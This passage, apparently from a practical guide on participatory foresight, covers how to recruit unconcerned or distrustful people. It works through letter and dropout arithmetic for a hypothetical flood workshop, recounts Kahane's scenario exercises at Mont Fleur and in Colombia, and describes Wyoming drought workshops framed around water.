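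The American study does show fairly well which people the offer attracted. Those who thought that politicians should stop talking and act, or that compromise means selling out, were more willing than others to accept the real invitation. This effect vanished when the same invitation offered a non-partisan expert instead of the member of Congress. Neblo and colleagues suggest that a concrete offer from a politician persuaded people that this one might actually listen.

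The study undermines the belief that people disgusted with ordinary politics don't want to take part, which is encouraging for an organiser who wants to reach them. It is less encouraging about the two groups of reluctant participants. People who trusted the government less were also less willing to come, and people who had paid little attention to immigration were less likely to end up in the session.

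### How many letters it takes

Suppose the council wants a workshop of 30 people. About 20% of the town's residents are unconcerned about flooding, so six places should go to them. The council writes to randomly chosen residents, and 2% of the unconcerned people volunteer, compared with 8% of everyone else. These rates are invented, but the overall response rate of 6.8% is close to what British assemblies get.

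Of the 1,000 people who receive letters, 200 are unconcerned about the issue, and 4 of them volunteer. Of the other 800, 64 volunteer. Unconcerned people therefore make up about 6% of the 68 volunteers, although they are a fifth of the town. If the council draws its 30 participants from this pool without a quota, it should expect to get one or two unconcerned people. A quota matching their share of the town would reserve six places for them, but the council could fill only four.

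Each letter produces on average 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 unconcerned volunteers, so the council must send 6 ÷ 0.004 = 1,500 letters to expect six. Even then, there is about a 45% chance that fewer than six unconcerned people will volunteer. To be about 90% sure of at least six, the council would need to send roughly 2,300 letters.

Then some of the volunteers drop out. If the council wants to expect six unconcerned people in the room on the day, the number of letters rises quickly:

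| Unconcerned volunteers who drop out | Volunteers needed | Letters needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1,500 |
| One in three | 9 | 2,250 |
| One in two | 12 | 3,000 |
| Two in three | 18 | 4,500 |

The last row is roughly the rate in the American sessions with members of Congress, where 66% of the people with places did not attend. Climate Assembly UK lost very few people once it began, and 103 of its 108 members took part in the final weekend. Some people had withdrawn before the first weekend, but the organisers replaced them from a reserve list. The council can do the same only if it has spare volunteers of the right kind, because a reserve list of 60 worried residents cannot supply a replacement for an unconcerned resident who cancels.

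Uneven dropout would lower the share of unconcerned participants further. If half of the unconcerned volunteers and a fifth of the others drop out, the original thousand letters yield 2 unconcerned people among about 53, or less than 4%. Neblo and colleagues found few differences between people who kept their promise to take part and people who didn't, so dropout may be more even than this. However, their sessions lasted only an hour.

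Random letters are a wasteful way to recruit for an exercise meant only to raise concern. If such an exercise needs 30 unconcerned people and hardly anyone else, the council would have to send 7,500 letters, before allowing for dropout, and turn away 480 concerned volunteers. It would do better to take a short version of the exercise to a meeting that unconcerned people already attend, such as the traders' association. Letters also work poorly for small professional groups. If only 60 firms matter and 12 of them are unconcerned, a response rate of 2% means that probably none of the 12 will come, so somebody has to telephone them all.

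### Inducements

Raising the response rate of unconcerned people from 2% to 4% halves the number of letters needed to recruit them, so it is worth spending money on. The simplest way is to pay participants. In Neblo and colleagues' survey, an offer of $25 increased stated interest by about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale, a small effect but nearly as large as that of the prospect of meeting a member of Congress. Climate Assembly UK paid each member £150 per weekend and covered travel, accommodation, food and, where relevant, childcare. Members who received welfare benefits could take vouchers instead if cash would have caused them problems.

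Payment matters most to people who lose income by attending. The Swedish forestry project had trouble partly because it offered no compensation to small-scale entrepreneurs, who could not spare the time. Payment matters less to executives, and many public officials cannot accept it. Someone like the developer might take a private offer of money as an attempt to buy his agreement, so the council should state the same flat rate in every invitation.

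A short session ought to help too, although survey respondents said they were about as interested in a day-long session as in an hour-long one. Neblo and colleagues suspect that respondents may not have thought about what giving up a day would involve. When the invitation was real, people with jobs were much less willing to accept. Attendance can also fall when sessions are repeated. One project in the European review had 57 participants at its first workshop, 9 at its second and 20 at its third. Organisers can probably expect unconcerned people to attend a single half-day at most.

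An invitation from a trusted peer seems likely to work better than one from a council officer, though the evidence is indirect. Organisers of a national workshop on food security in Bangladesh wanted to hear from rural young people, so they went through an international charity with existing contacts in civil society, which found the participants and arranged consultations with them. In the coastal town, the best person to ring the shopkeeper might be another shopkeeper, ideally one who also doubts the flood plan. A call from a neighbour who has campaigned on flooding for years will sound like more campaigning.

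Distrustful people often care more about whether they can affect the result. During a forestry project in Slovakia, members of a minority held back in the workshop after bad experiences at earlier public meetings, and one said "they won't take our comments seriously anyway". The American results suggest that the person who will make the decision should sign the invitation and attend. An eminent outside expert may be a poor substitute. But the chance to influence flood policy does little to attract someone who doesn't care about flooding.

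### Senior people who send deputies

Chief executives and ministers often accept an invitation and then send a deputy. The deputy may know the details better and speak more freely, but usually cannot commit the organisation and may not be able to convey what the exercise was like.

An unconcerned organisation may also send someone who is already concerned. If the council invites the managing director of a hotel chain who thinks flooding is a minor matter, the chain may well send its sustainability manager, who has worried about flooding for years. The organiser then sees the chain on the attendance list and counts it as a success, even though the unconcerned director is absent. Organisers should therefore judge recruitment by who attends and what views they hold, and treat the names of organisations as secondary.

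The simplest precaution is to ask for a named person, explain why it has to be that person, and state in the invitation whether a substitute may come. If the managing director can spare only an hour, the council could run the scenarios with deputies in the morning and have their superiors join at the end to hear the hardest choices from the deputies and respond. Location can also help. One European project held a workshop in Brussels to make it easier for EU officials to attend.

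Senior people who will not come on any terms can be interviewed instead. Andersen and colleagues found that very few people refused an interview; in the Slovak project, 2 out of 40 did. An interview at least lets the group hear the person's objections, though it does not change how participants deal with one another.

Having senior people in the room can also silence everyone else. One organiser interviewed for the 2023 study warned against putting officials of different ranks together and assuming they are "just going to start discussing". An organiser who needs both senior and junior people can put them in separate groups, then compare the results.

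### The outnumbered sceptic

A single sceptic among 29 worried people is in an uncomfortable position, even though his presence lets the convenor claim to have included every opinion. The others may treat him as a curiosity or take turns correcting him. He may go quiet, or defend his view more fiercely than he otherwise would.

Well-meant seating plans can produce the same result at a smaller scale. Climate Assembly UK mixed each table on all seven selection criteria and changed the plan regularly so that members met many different people. If the tables seated about eight, an even spread would have put one or two low-concern members at each, and the three members who were not at all concerned would have sat at different tables. A professional facilitator sat with every group, which must have helped, but a facilitator could not give these members someone at the table who shared their view.

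Suppose the council recruits its six unconcerned residents and divides the 30 participants into five tables of six. If it spreads the six evenly, four of them will each be the only unconcerned person at their table. If it seats them in pairs, two tables will have none, but pairs can move to those tables at lunch. Everyone then hears from people who aren't worried, and none of the six has to argue alone.

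Some organisers in the 2023 study alternated discussion with time for participants to write down their own thoughts, which brought out different points of view. This should help anyone who expects to be in a minority, because they can state an opinion before hearing how many people disagree. The Bangladeshi consultations suggest that the council could also hold a short meeting beforehand for unconcerned residents only, and ask a few of them to take its conclusions to the main workshop. They would then be speaking for others as well as themselves.

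How many sceptics to invite depends on the purpose. An assembly that claims to represent the public has to include sceptics roughly in proportion to their share of the population. If a council mainly wants its drainage plan checked, two well-informed doubters may be enough, provided they sit together and the engineers have to answer them.

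## Bringing together people who distrust one another

A balanced invitation list is no use if the people on it refuse to meet one another. The farmer in the coastal town may be willing to discuss flooding, but not with the councillors who seem ready to give up his fields. The best-known method for such cases is transformative scenario planning, which Adam Kahane developed from his work in South Africa in 1991–92 and then used in many other countries.

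### Three conditions and five steps

Kahane came from Royal Dutch Shell, whose managers used scenarios to adapt to events they could not control. In Ethik und Militär's *Transformative Scenario Planning*, an extract from his book, he uses the example of crime to explain how his own method differs. People in a dangerous neighbourhood can adapt by buying locks and alarms, or work with others to reduce crime. Reducing crime requires people with real influence over the situation, many of whom may be at odds with one another.

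He gives three conditions for using the method. The participants see their situation as unacceptable, unstable or unsustainable. They cannot change it alone or with only their friends and colleagues. They are also too polarised to tackle it directly, because they disagree about the solution and often about what the problem is.

The first condition matters most for recruitment. Meeting an enemy takes time and hurts people's pride, and it can damage their standing with their own side. They accept this if carrying on as before looks worse. They don't need to agree on what is wrong, because each can find the situation intolerable for different reasons. Shalumbu and Spear, who describe the method's use in Namibia, similarly write that it brings together "concerned stakeholders" whose perspectives often conflict.

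Transformative scenario planning therefore addresses distrust but does little about low concern. In the coastal town, it might suit the council, the farmer and the campaigner against the sea wall, because all three dislike the present situation. It offers nothing to the shopkeeper, who sees no problem to solve. The developer does not meet the second condition, at least until March, because he expects to win his appeal without help.

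The five steps are:

1. Convene a team from across the whole system. The organisers recruit influential people from every camp, so that between them they understand the situation and can affect it.
2. Observe what is happening. The members pool what they know about the present and try to agree on a description of it.
3. Construct stories about what could happen. They propose many, test whether each is plausible and consistent, and keep a few.
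4. Discover what can and must be done. They ask what the stories imply for their own choices.
5. Act to transform the system. Members take what they have learned back to their organisations and act on it, together or separately.

Kahane worked these steps out over 20 years of trial and error and treats them as guideposts. He adds that the team needs a "container", meaning surroundings that feel safe enough for frank talk but still allow friction. People must be able to meet their opponents without looking like traitors to their own side, have their views challenged, and work without interruption.

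### Mont Fleur, South Africa

In February 1990, President F. W. de Klerk announced the release of Nelson Mandela and legalised the African National Congress (ANC) and other opposition parties. South Africa did not hold its first election open to all races until April 1994. In between, South Africans argued, and sometimes fought, about what should replace apartheid.

In mid-1991, the economist Pieter le Roux was asked to organise another conference on the country's economic future, but he thought it was time for something different, according to Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* (1992), which reprints the team's report with a later introduction by Kahane. He and Vincent Maphai, a political scientist who also worked at the University of the Western Cape, first wanted to produce an opposition response to scenarios from two large companies, the miner Anglo American and the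 financial group Old Mutual. Kahane, whom le Roux had asked to lead the meetings, suggested including people who would challenge the team's thinking, and the organisers then decided to recruit from across the emerging political and economic system.

They consulted members of the ANC and of the more radical Pan-Africanist Congress (PAC), and hand-picked 22 politicians, business people, trade unionists, academics and activists. The team's report describes the group as left-of-centre, and Kahane calls it "opposition-dominated". Johann Liebenberg, an executive of the Chamber of Mines, represented the establishment that many of the others had spent years fighting. Nobody came from the Inkatha Freedom Party, whose supporters were then in violent conflict with the ANC's, and Kahane writes in his introduction that this diminished the project.

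The Swiss Development Agency and the Friedrich Ebert Stiftung, a German political foundation, paid for the exercise. The members took part in a personal capacity. They named the scenarios after the conference centre where they met, Mont Fleur, to show that the results belonged to the group rather than to any institution.

The team held three workshops of three days each, in September 1991, November 1991 and March 1992. In the first, they came up with 30 stories, some of which embarrassed the teller's own side. Trevor Manuel of the ANC, whose party had the slogan "Growth through Redistribution", proposed a story of growth through repression, as in Chile. Mosebyane Malatsi of the PAC described the Chinese army helping the opposition to defeat the government, but realised as soon as he had told the story that it could not happen. Nine stories passed tests for plausibility and consistency, and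 the team had reduced these to four by the end of the second workshop.

These four scenarios differ in whether the negotiations produce a settlement, whether a settlement leads to a rapid and decisive transition, and, if so, whether the new government's policies are sustainable.

| Scenario | What happens | Whose hopes it challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Ostrich | Talks fail, and the government rules with chosen allies amid resistance and repression | Government and business figures who wanted a deal with their allies only |
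| Lame Duck | A long transition full of vetoes leaves the government too weak to act | The National Party, then in power, which wanted vetoes over a coalition government |
| Icarus | An elected government overspends, and the economy crashes | People on the left who hoped that public money could end poverty quickly |
| Flight of the Flamingos | Democracy and growth develop gradually together | Anyone who thought disaster inevitable |

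In mid-1992, the team published a short report as an insert in a national newspaper. It also produced a 30-minute video with cartoons and presented the scenarios to more than 50 groups, including the leaderships of the ANC and PAC. De Klerk reportedly responded, "I am not an Ostrich."

The PAC still refused to give up its armed struggle when the Mont Fleur scenarios were presented to it. In one account, a member of its executive committee asked why there was no scenario of a successful revolution. Malatsi replied that he had tried and could not construct a convincing one, and Le Roux recalled that nobody on the committee could either. The committee then spent a full day debating its strategy, and the party later laid down its arms and stood for election. Malatsi said that Mont Fleur had influenced many of these changes, directly or indirectly.

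### Destino Colombia

In 1995, a Colombian businessman, Manuel José Carvajal, read about Mont Fleur and wanted something similar for his country, where guerrillas, paramilitaries, drug traffickers and the army had been fighting for decades. He had almost given up for lack of support when he met Juan Manuel Santos, a journalist turned politician with the same idea. The Systems Thinker's *New Stories Can Generate New Realities* gives Kahane's account of what followed.

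Santos and Carvajal called a large meeting of leaders from politics, business, the military, the church and universities. Guerrillas joined by telephone from a secret location. A Communist councillor saw a paramilitary leader across the room and asked Santos whether he had to sit down with a man who had tried to have him killed five times. Santos replied that he was inviting him to sit down so that there would be no sixth attempt.

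One of the guerrillas asked whether they would have to accept a ceasefire before taking part. Kahane told them a scenario process was not a negotiation and that the only precondition was "a willingness to talk and to listen". If he had demanded a ceasefire, the guerrillas would have had to make their largest concession before the first workshop.

By the end of the meeting, Santos had decided that he was too partisan to convene the exercise, and he handed it to a broader committee. The committee accepted guerrillas, paramilitaries, military officers, peasants, trade unionists, business people and others as legitimate participants. It excluded drug traffickers, and it also excluded anyone from the administration of President Ernesto Samper, because many people thought that traffickers had helped to finance his campaign. Carvajal came to regret the administration's exclusion, which he thought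 was why the government ignored the scenarios until Samper left office.

The team met three times over four months in 1997, for a total of ten days, at a farm outside Medellín. Soldiers with machine guns guarded the site. The government had offered safe passage to the two main guerrilla groups, the FARC and the ELN, but they considered the journey too dangerous, so three guerrillas took part by telephone from a maximum-security prison and a fourth from exile in Costa Rica. One of the prisoners called from a pay phone to comment on the draft scenarios and said he had coins for only a few minutes.

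At first, people kept away from the two speakerphones, and some feared retribution for what they might say. Kahane raised this fear openly, and the guerrillas promised not to kill anyone for anything said in the meetings. The team also agreed on rules, such as speaking frankly, assuming good faith and keeping confidences. In later breaks, participants gathered round the phones to continue talking.

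One landowner said that he did not trust the guerrillas at all and that a stronger military campaign offered the best hope of peace. Most of the other participants hoped for a negotiated solution. They didn't have to agree with him, and his position became the basis of one of the four scenarios, "Forward March!", in which the government crushes the guerrillas. The other three scenarios were "When the Sun Rises We'll See", in which the country drifts into chaos; "A Bird in the Hand Is Worth Two in the Bush", in which the two sides reach a compromise; and "In Unity Lies Strength", in which people become more respectful and cooperative from the bottom up.

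The team published a summary in all the major newspapers, showed a video on national television and held meetings in the regional capitals. For years, Kahane saw no sign of a larger effect. Later presidents tried policies that resembled the scenarios. Andrés Pastrana attempted a settlement and failed, and Álvaro Uribe, elected in 2002, pursued a military campaign. In 2012, Santos, by then president, spoke at the launch of one of Kahane's books, where he called the scenarios prophetic and presented his own programme as the fourth of them. His government signed a peace agreement with the FARC in 2016.

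The effect on individuals is easier to see. Iván Duque, a paramilitary commander, spent one evening of the workshops drinking and playing the guitar with a retired general and Jaime Caicedo, the head of the Communist Party. Many years later, Kahane heard that Duque's superior had sent men to kill Caicedo and that Duque had talked his superior out of it, partly by telling him about that evening. If this second-hand story is true, the evening helped save Caicedo's life.

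### Why stories can be easier than negotiation

Participants in a scenario workshop can describe an outcome without accepting it. Negotiators have to be more careful, because the other side can treat a remark as an offer and their own side can treat it as a betrayal. Bojer and Winter (2024), practitioners at Kahane's consulting firm, Reos Partners, distinguish three kinds of conversation about the future in *Transformative scenarios*. When people discuss what will happen, they compete to be right. When they discuss what should happen, they promote their own interests. When they discuss what could happen, there are many right answers, and people from different places can contribute different ones.

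The finished set of scenarios can include outcomes that some participants reject. The Colombian landowner and the guerrillas could both accept a set that contained a military victory and a negotiated compromise, because each only had to admit that the other's story was possible. In the coastal town, the farmer could help write a scenario in which he loses his fields to the sea, and this would not mean he had agreed to give them up. The council could accept a scenario in which its preferred line of defences costs twice the estimate. They would then share an account of how each outcome might come about, which would give them something to discuss other than who is to blame.

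Participants often go back to arguing for their own side. Bojer and Winter set a ground rule that the workshop is for exploration, and they interrupt people who start campaigning. This probably works better if the facilitator interrupts both sides about equally often.

Even so, the Mont Fleur scenarios do not fully separate what could happen from what should happen. Three of the four are warnings, and the fourth describes a country that avoids all three mistakes, so any reader can tell what the team recommends. Global Business Network describes this as a process of elimination, in which participants agreed that revolution, continued minority rule, a tightly limited majority government and socialism could not work. People who had believed in one of these had conceded a good deal by the end, although nobody had asked them to.

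Distrustful participants may expect this, so the organiser should explain beforehand that the group will judge plausibility by evidence that anyone can challenge. Bojer and Winter say that when one participant dismisses a story as implausible, another often replies that it is already happening in their community. If the engineers in the coastal town say that the pumps cannot all fail at once, the group should hear from somebody who remembers the night they did.

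Scenarios also do not settle the dispute. The council still has to vote on where the defences will go, and the farmer will still gain or lose by the result. Global Business Network recommends holding such exercises before or alongside formal negotiations, but separately from them.

### Terms to settle before the first meeting

Confidential interviews will show which terms of participation worry people most. The organiser should then put the terms in writing and send everyone the same version, because a private assurance to one side looks like favouritism if the other side hears of it.

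The first step is to choose a convenor. Santos helped by calling the Colombian meeting and then by stepping back. Several convenors can also share the job. The Dinokeng scenarios, a later South African exercise, had six, including an archbishop, according to the Dinokeng Scenario Team. In the town, the council could convene the exercise jointly with the farmers' union and the campaigners, as long as each of the three can block a change to the terms.

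Participants also need to know who is paying and what influence the funder has. Foreign funders may have looked fairly neutral at Mont Fleur, but a foreign funder could be the worst choice where one side already accuses the other of serving outsiders. The terms of any funding should state that the funder has no say in who takes part or what is written, and that it will see the scenarios at the same time as everyone else.

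A rule against attributing remarks protects participants from their own side as well as from their opponents. Under the widely used Chatham House Rule, participants may repeat what they heard but may not reveal who said it or which organisation the speaker belongs to. Kahane's *Facing a Tough Problem With a Polarized Group?* describes a 2017 workshop in south-western Colombia for which the organisers interviewed all 40 participants and circulated a selection of their exact words without names. Exact quotation lets people recognise their own concerns in the report, but a distinctive phrase can identify the speaker. Paraphrase is safer where people know each other well enough to recognise a speaker's phrasing.

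Participants at Mont Fleur and in a later exercise in Cyprus spoke as individuals. This allows an official to explore an idea that their party opposes, but the party can also disown the result. If the organiser needs the participants' organisations to act afterwards, they should ask each participant at the outset to brief their superiors at agreed points.

Practitioners write little about the right to withdraw, although a nervous participant is likely to ask about it. People should be able to leave at any time without giving a reason, and to have their names removed from anything not yet published. Their ideas are harder to remove, since others may have built on them. It's sensible to tell participants that their ideas will stay in the text without attribution unless the ideas would identify them. The organiser should decide in advance what happens if a whole side walks out. The rest can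 continue, but they can no longer present the result as the work of all sides.

Disagreement over who controls the text can cause trouble late in the process, when people have already put in a lot of time. If everyone can veto every sentence, the exercise becomes a negotiation again and will probably produce something bland. Distrustful participants will suspect that the conclusions were decided before the workshop if the organisers have the final word. A reasonable compromise is to let participants veto descriptions of their own side and add a signed or anonymous dissent. Nobody should be able to delete a scenario merely because it is unwelcome.

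Participants need to be safe on the journey, at the venue and after they go home. The Cypriot team, half Greek Cypriot and half Turkish Cypriot, held its workshops in Austria because its members could not talk openly on the island. In most places, participants risk losing a job or a contract, and the most useful precautions are routine, such as keeping the list of participants off shared computers and not making recordings. Organisers shouldn't promise protection that only somebody else can provide, as in Colombia, where the promise that mattered had to come from the guerrillas.

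Press coverage can quickly undo the other terms. At the 2017 workshop, one politician insisted that nobody take photographs because he didn't want people to know he was meeting his rivals. But Mont Fleur owed much of its effect to newspapers, video and the prominence of its members. The usual solution is to keep quiet until the team has agreed on the scenarios, then publish them with the names of those who consent. The participants should also agree on a short statement to use if news of the meeting leaks.

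### When people will not share a room

Some people will refuse to be in the same room on any terms. The Colombian telephone link let the guerrillas join live discussion without travelling. A video call would now be easier to arrange, though it would also be easier to record secretly.

If people don't want to speak to each other, the organiser can hold separate sessions. For example, the farmers and the councillors could each write three scenarios for the town and then exchange them. Each group may ask only two questions about each scenario: what would have to happen first, and what evidence suggests that it could. The groups then revise their scenarios and exchange them again. People in separate groups find it easier to admit doubts about their own position, but they can reinforce each other's suspicions of the other group, so a facilitator should ask each group to write at least one scenario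 in which its own plan goes wrong.

A go-between can carry drafts between the two sides and explain them to each. At Camp David in 1978, Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt got on so badly in their first meetings that President Jimmy Carter kept them apart for most of the remaining talks, while the Americans took each new draft to both sides. The job is easier in a foresight exercise because nobody has to sign a treaty. But both sides still depend on the go-between to report accurately, so a written text that both can see is safer than oral summaries. Two go-betweens, one trusted by each side, can also check each other.

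The Delphi method hides who holds which opinion. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed it in the 1950s. The organiser sends a panel the same questions, collects their answers and reasons, and returns a summary without names. The panel members answer again after reading it, and the process usually runs for two or more rounds. Members can change their minds without losing face, and they don't know whether an argument came from a minister or a junior engineer.

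Many Delphi exercises aim for agreement, which can be misleading when a panel consists of two hostile camps. Suppose the council asks 12 people how likely the sea is to breach the old wall by 2050. Six answer 10% and six answer 70%. The mean and the median are both 40%, a figure none of them gave. If the organiser reports only the 40% and asks everyone to reconsider, some may move towards it because it looks like the group's opinion.

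It would be better to report the two clusters with their reasons. Perhaps the people who said 10% assume that the council will repair the pumps and maintain the wall, while the others assume that it won't. In the second round, the organiser can ask for two estimates, one with the repairs and one without. If everybody now says about 10% with repairs and 70% without, they agree about the risk in each case but disagree about whether the council will do the work. The council could respond by publishing a repair schedule, whereas a better flood model would not resolve the disagreement.

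Even when responses are anonymous to the panel, the organiser usually knows who wrote what, so the panel has to trust the organiser. Questionnaires also do little to build relationships. Duque probably would not have pleaded for the life of someone he knew only as an anonymous respondent. An organiser who wants to improve relations should therefore treat the remote formats as a first stage and ask after each round whether people are now willing to meet.

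### What the evaluations can support

Most of the evidence about these exercises comes from the people who run them. Kahane is fairly open about this problem. Kahane (2012), in *Transformative scenario planning*, a journal article that summarises the method, says that some teams changed their situation and others failed. In The Systems Thinker, he says that he has often not really known which had happened. But practitioners choose which cases to write about, and they are unlikely to choose an exercise that collapsed in its first week.

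Mont Fleur shows how hard it is to establish whether a foresight exercise had a political effect. After 1994, the ANC government surprised many people with its strict control of spending. Manuel, as finance minister, said there was "not a straight line" from Mont Fleur to government policy but a fair amount went back to it. However, Kahane acknowledges that the global economic consensus also favoured such policies. Manuel and another participant, Tito Mboweni, who later became governor of the central bank, also had great influence for many years. The organisers had deliberately picked people likely to become powerful, so some of them would have shaped policy even without the workshops.

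Galer (2004), in *Scenarios of change in South Africa*, compared Mont Fleur with the corporate scenarios of the period. He had been a scenario planner in industry and thanked Kahane for advice, but he did not organise Mont Fleur. The corporate teams reached far larger audiences. Anglo American's team presented to 25,000–30,000 people, and the Old Mutual team, which worked with the bank Nedcor, presented to more than 45,000. Since these teams also warned about the economy, Mont Fleur's influence is very difficult to separate from theirs. Galer also cited a study published through the United Nations Development Programme that called Mont Fleur "a spectacular success", but the study relied mainly on interviews with participants. He left it to later research to determine whether the scenarios had helped to build political consensus.

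The Colombian project offers even weaker evidence of political effects, but somewhat better evidence of effects on participants. In a 2006 report that Kahane quotes, the political scientist Angelika Rettberg found that the project most affected participants' perceptions, attitudes and stereotypes, and seemed to have less impact on their professional lives and on public policy. Santos's later praise is weak evidence against this, because he had helped start the project and was presenting his own government as its fulfilment. The scenarios' apparent accuracy isn't very impressive either. They described drift, compromise, war and reform, which cover most of what could happen in a civil conflict, so later events were almost bound to resemble one of them.

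*Can scenario planning catalyse transformational change?* (Totin, Butler and colleagues, 2018) is a more systematic evaluation. The researchers interviewed 26 participants a year after a workshop on food security and climate change in Koutiala, a farming district in Mali. Participants said they had learned from others and made new contacts, but their understanding of how the parts of the food system fitted together had improved only a little. A few had changed what they did, and there was no evident effect on policy. Totin and colleagues concluded that a single exercise is unlikely to be enough and should be part of a longer process that also involves people at national level.

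This is useful evidence about scenario workshops, but it doesn't test whether Kahane's method works with enemies, because the exercise followed a different procedure. Totin and colleagues had participants consider natural, social, political, economic, cultural and technological influences on the future. The exercise is easy to confuse with Kahane's method because Foresight4Food (2026) lists transformative scenario planning in Koutiala among its case studies. The evaluation was also not fully independent, since the researchers carried it out under the same agricultural research programme that ran the exercise.

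The literature on southern Africa has a similar problem. Freeth and Drimie (2016), who wrote in *Participatory Scenario Planning* about turning scenario "stakeholders" into scenario "owners", were both close to this kind of work. Freeth had co-written a piece for Reos Partners about the Southern Africa Food Lab, which Reos had helped to found (Magner and Freeth, 2015), and SAPECS names Drimie as the Lab's director. Insiders can notice things that a visiting evaluator would miss, but their judgement cannot replace an outside assessment.

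It seems likely that people who complete one of these exercises often come away with better relationships and a better understanding of their opponents. There is very little evidence that the exercises change a country. An organiser can reasonably promise participants the personal benefits if they can spare the time. In Cyprus, each participant gave about 15 days.

### Differences of power

Critics also object that dialogue can hide differences of power. A mining executive and a trade unionist may get equal time to speak and end up on first-name terms, but only the executive can close a mine. If the weaker side becomes more understanding while the stronger side keeps its advantages, the exercise may have made an unfair situation more comfortable.

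Galer discusses several South African critics who made a version of this argument. Sampie Terreblanche saw the scenario projects of the time largely as part of big business's effort to keep its privileged position in a democratic South Africa. Patrick Bond complained in 1993 that the carefully chosen participants cared more about reaching a deal than about good analysis. Galer sees some truth in Terreblanche's charge. He replies to Bond that the exercises had value as conversations even where the analysis was weak.

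The charge only partly fits Mont Fleur, because its organisers came from a university aligned with the ANC and had set out to answer the companies. Even so, its most influential scenario reassured business, and its message to poor people's representatives was that they should lower their expectations. That may have been sound economics, but some people stood to gain from it and others to lose, and 22 hand-picked people had no mandate to settle the matter.

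Bojer and Winter argue that dialogue reduces inequality. They say that people with rank, money or skill at persuasion tend to win debates, whereas people with less power are consistently more comfortable exploring possibilities. Those with more power sometimes feel they are losing something. This is plausible, and it fits Kahane's story of Liebenberg calmly writing Malatsi's words about an "illegitimate, racist regime" on a flip chart. However, the claim comes from facilitators who sell the method, and they offer no measurements of who spoke or whose ideas were kept.

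Even if they are right, they are describing only what happens during the exercise. Antanas Mockus, a former mayor of Bogotá, told Kahane that some business people and landowners had probably taken the "Forward March!" scenario to the Uribe government as a blueprint. Everyone, including the guerrillas, had helped to write the scenarios, and this one described the guerrillas' defeat. If Mockus was right, the people with access to the president then chose the scenario they preferred.

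An organiser cannot remove such differences but can avoid adding to them. The weaker side may need its own technical adviser, compensation for lost wages and time to prepare separately. The final report can state which participants had the power to carry out each scenario and which would lose from it. For example, if the council holds an exercise on where flood defences should run, the report should state that the councillors will decide and that the farmer could lose his land.

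The organiser also should not ask weaker participants to give up other forms of pressure in return for a seat. Kahane says that protests, sanctions and armed resistance helped bring about the South African forums of the early 1990s. If the farmer is preparing a legal challenge to the flood plan, he should be free to continue it while attending, because the council might have less reason to listen to him without it.

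## Framing the issue within an agenda participants already care about

Even with good terms and a trusted convenor, the shopkeeper in the coastal town has no reason to spend half a day on flooding. An organiser who wants people like her to take part has to start with something they already spend time and money on, and bring in the contested issue where it affects what they are doing.

### From a contested issue to a shared task

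If the county board of an irrigated valley disagrees about climate change, it would be better to ask members "How will this valley have enough water in 2045?" than "How should we respond to climate change?" They can answer the water question without first accepting that there is something to respond to. Ranchers, builders and the town's water manager all need water, and most of them have dealt with shortages before.

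The exercise is now about water, and climate is one of several drivers, alongside population growth, crop prices and leaking pipes. People can disagree about how strong each driver will be and still work on the plan. The Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council's *ECSP Scenario Planning Toolkit 2023* (2023), for groups concerned with fishing off the US East Coast, contains a two-day agenda of this kind. Participants first discuss a "management challenge" and the problem they want the scenarios to help solve. They then hear about drivers such as climate, society and technology, add their own, and vote on which uncertainties matter most. An organiser could likewise treat AGI as one driver of, for example, a region's electricity demand.

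This only works if the contested driver can change the answer. Suppose the valley can count on 50 million cubic metres of water in a dry year and uses 44 million. Growth will add 4 million to demand by 2045, leaving 2 million to spare. If warming also cuts the dry-year supply by a tenth, to 45 million, the valley will be 3 million short. Warming without growth would leave 1 million to spare. The shortage appears only when the group considers both, so the board has a practical reason to discuss climate, regardless of anyone's politics.

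### Finding the broader agenda

The confidential interviews are the best place to start. The assessor asked people what will take up most of their time and money, and can count which subjects they raised without prompting, especially subjects shared by people who disagree about other things.

Budgets are a useful check on interviews, because people sometimes tell an interviewer what they think they ought to care about. Capital budgets are particularly helpful, since they list things that have to last for decades. The organiser should then look through minutes and agendas for pending decisions, such as bond votes, permits and contracts about to expire. A decision due in the next year or two gives busy people a reason to come now.

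The organiser can then compare the candidates:

| Candidate agenda | Do the invitees manage it? | Is a decision open? | Could a warmer climate change the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs to the school roof | No, the school board does | Yes, this summer | Hardly |
| Faster internet for outlying farms | Partly | No, the county has signed the contract | No |
| Volunteer fire service | Partly | Yes, two new engines | Yes, if fires become more frequent |
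| Water storage and mains | Yes | Yes, a bond vote in 14 months | Yes, it affects how much storage to build |

Water is the best choice here, and the fire service could work for a second session. If no open decision depends on the contested issue, the organiser should probably invite different people or wait.

The question should name a place, a year and something people want. The year should fall within the working life of whatever the county is about to buy, so that looking 20 years ahead seems like ordinary prudence. It's worth trying the question on a few interviewees, including at least one reluctant one. If they ask what the meeting is really about, the question sounds as if it's hiding the meeting's real purpose.

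### The Wyoming workshops

The best-documented example comes from Wyoming, a dry, conservative state with a large energy industry. Keller, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Unwinding the spiral of silence in rural America*, wanted to get rural people talking about climate risks. In a "spiral of silence", people keep quiet because they think they are in the minority, and everyone else's silence then seems to confirm it. In a separate 2022 survey, 90% of Wyoming respondents believed the climate was changing, although half did not believe humans had caused the recent warming. Many residents underestimated how many of their neighbours believed the climate was changing.

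The researchers began with a statewide survey in May and June 2022. They emailed 732 members of a randomly recruited panel, and 557 answered. Most respondents agreed that every season was getting warmer, and over 75% agreed that drought was increasing in their community. But when asked whether their community had the information it needed to deal with future water risks, 43.5% were unsure and the rest split almost evenly between yes and no. Only 14.1% thought support was available to help with the costs.

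Respondents mostly saw the danger as falling on something other than themselves. While 69.1% saw a lot of risk or extreme risk to plants and animals, only 18.2% saw a large risk to themselves. An organiser could have concluded from the drought figures alone that nearly everyone was concerned, or from the personal risk figures alone that hardly anyone was.

Keller and colleagues used these results to design the workshops:

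| Survey result | What the workshops did |
|---|---|
| 83% had experienced drought in their community in the past 20 years | Began with memories of drought or another water hazard |
| 49% saw little or no risk to themselves, and most reported weak emotions | Asked what people had seen, heard, smelled and felt |
| 92% were at least moderately concerned about drought in the next five years | Moved from past droughts to future ones |
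| 57.6% spent little or no time talking about how to deal with water risks | Had people talk in pairs and then share their answers with the group |

The team ran three workshops, in Powell, Sheridan and Torrington, between November 2023 and January 2024. The 27 participants included ranchers, bankers, local officials, land-use planners and estate agents. The university's Extension service recommended most of the people invited. Its local staff already knew the communities and also attended.

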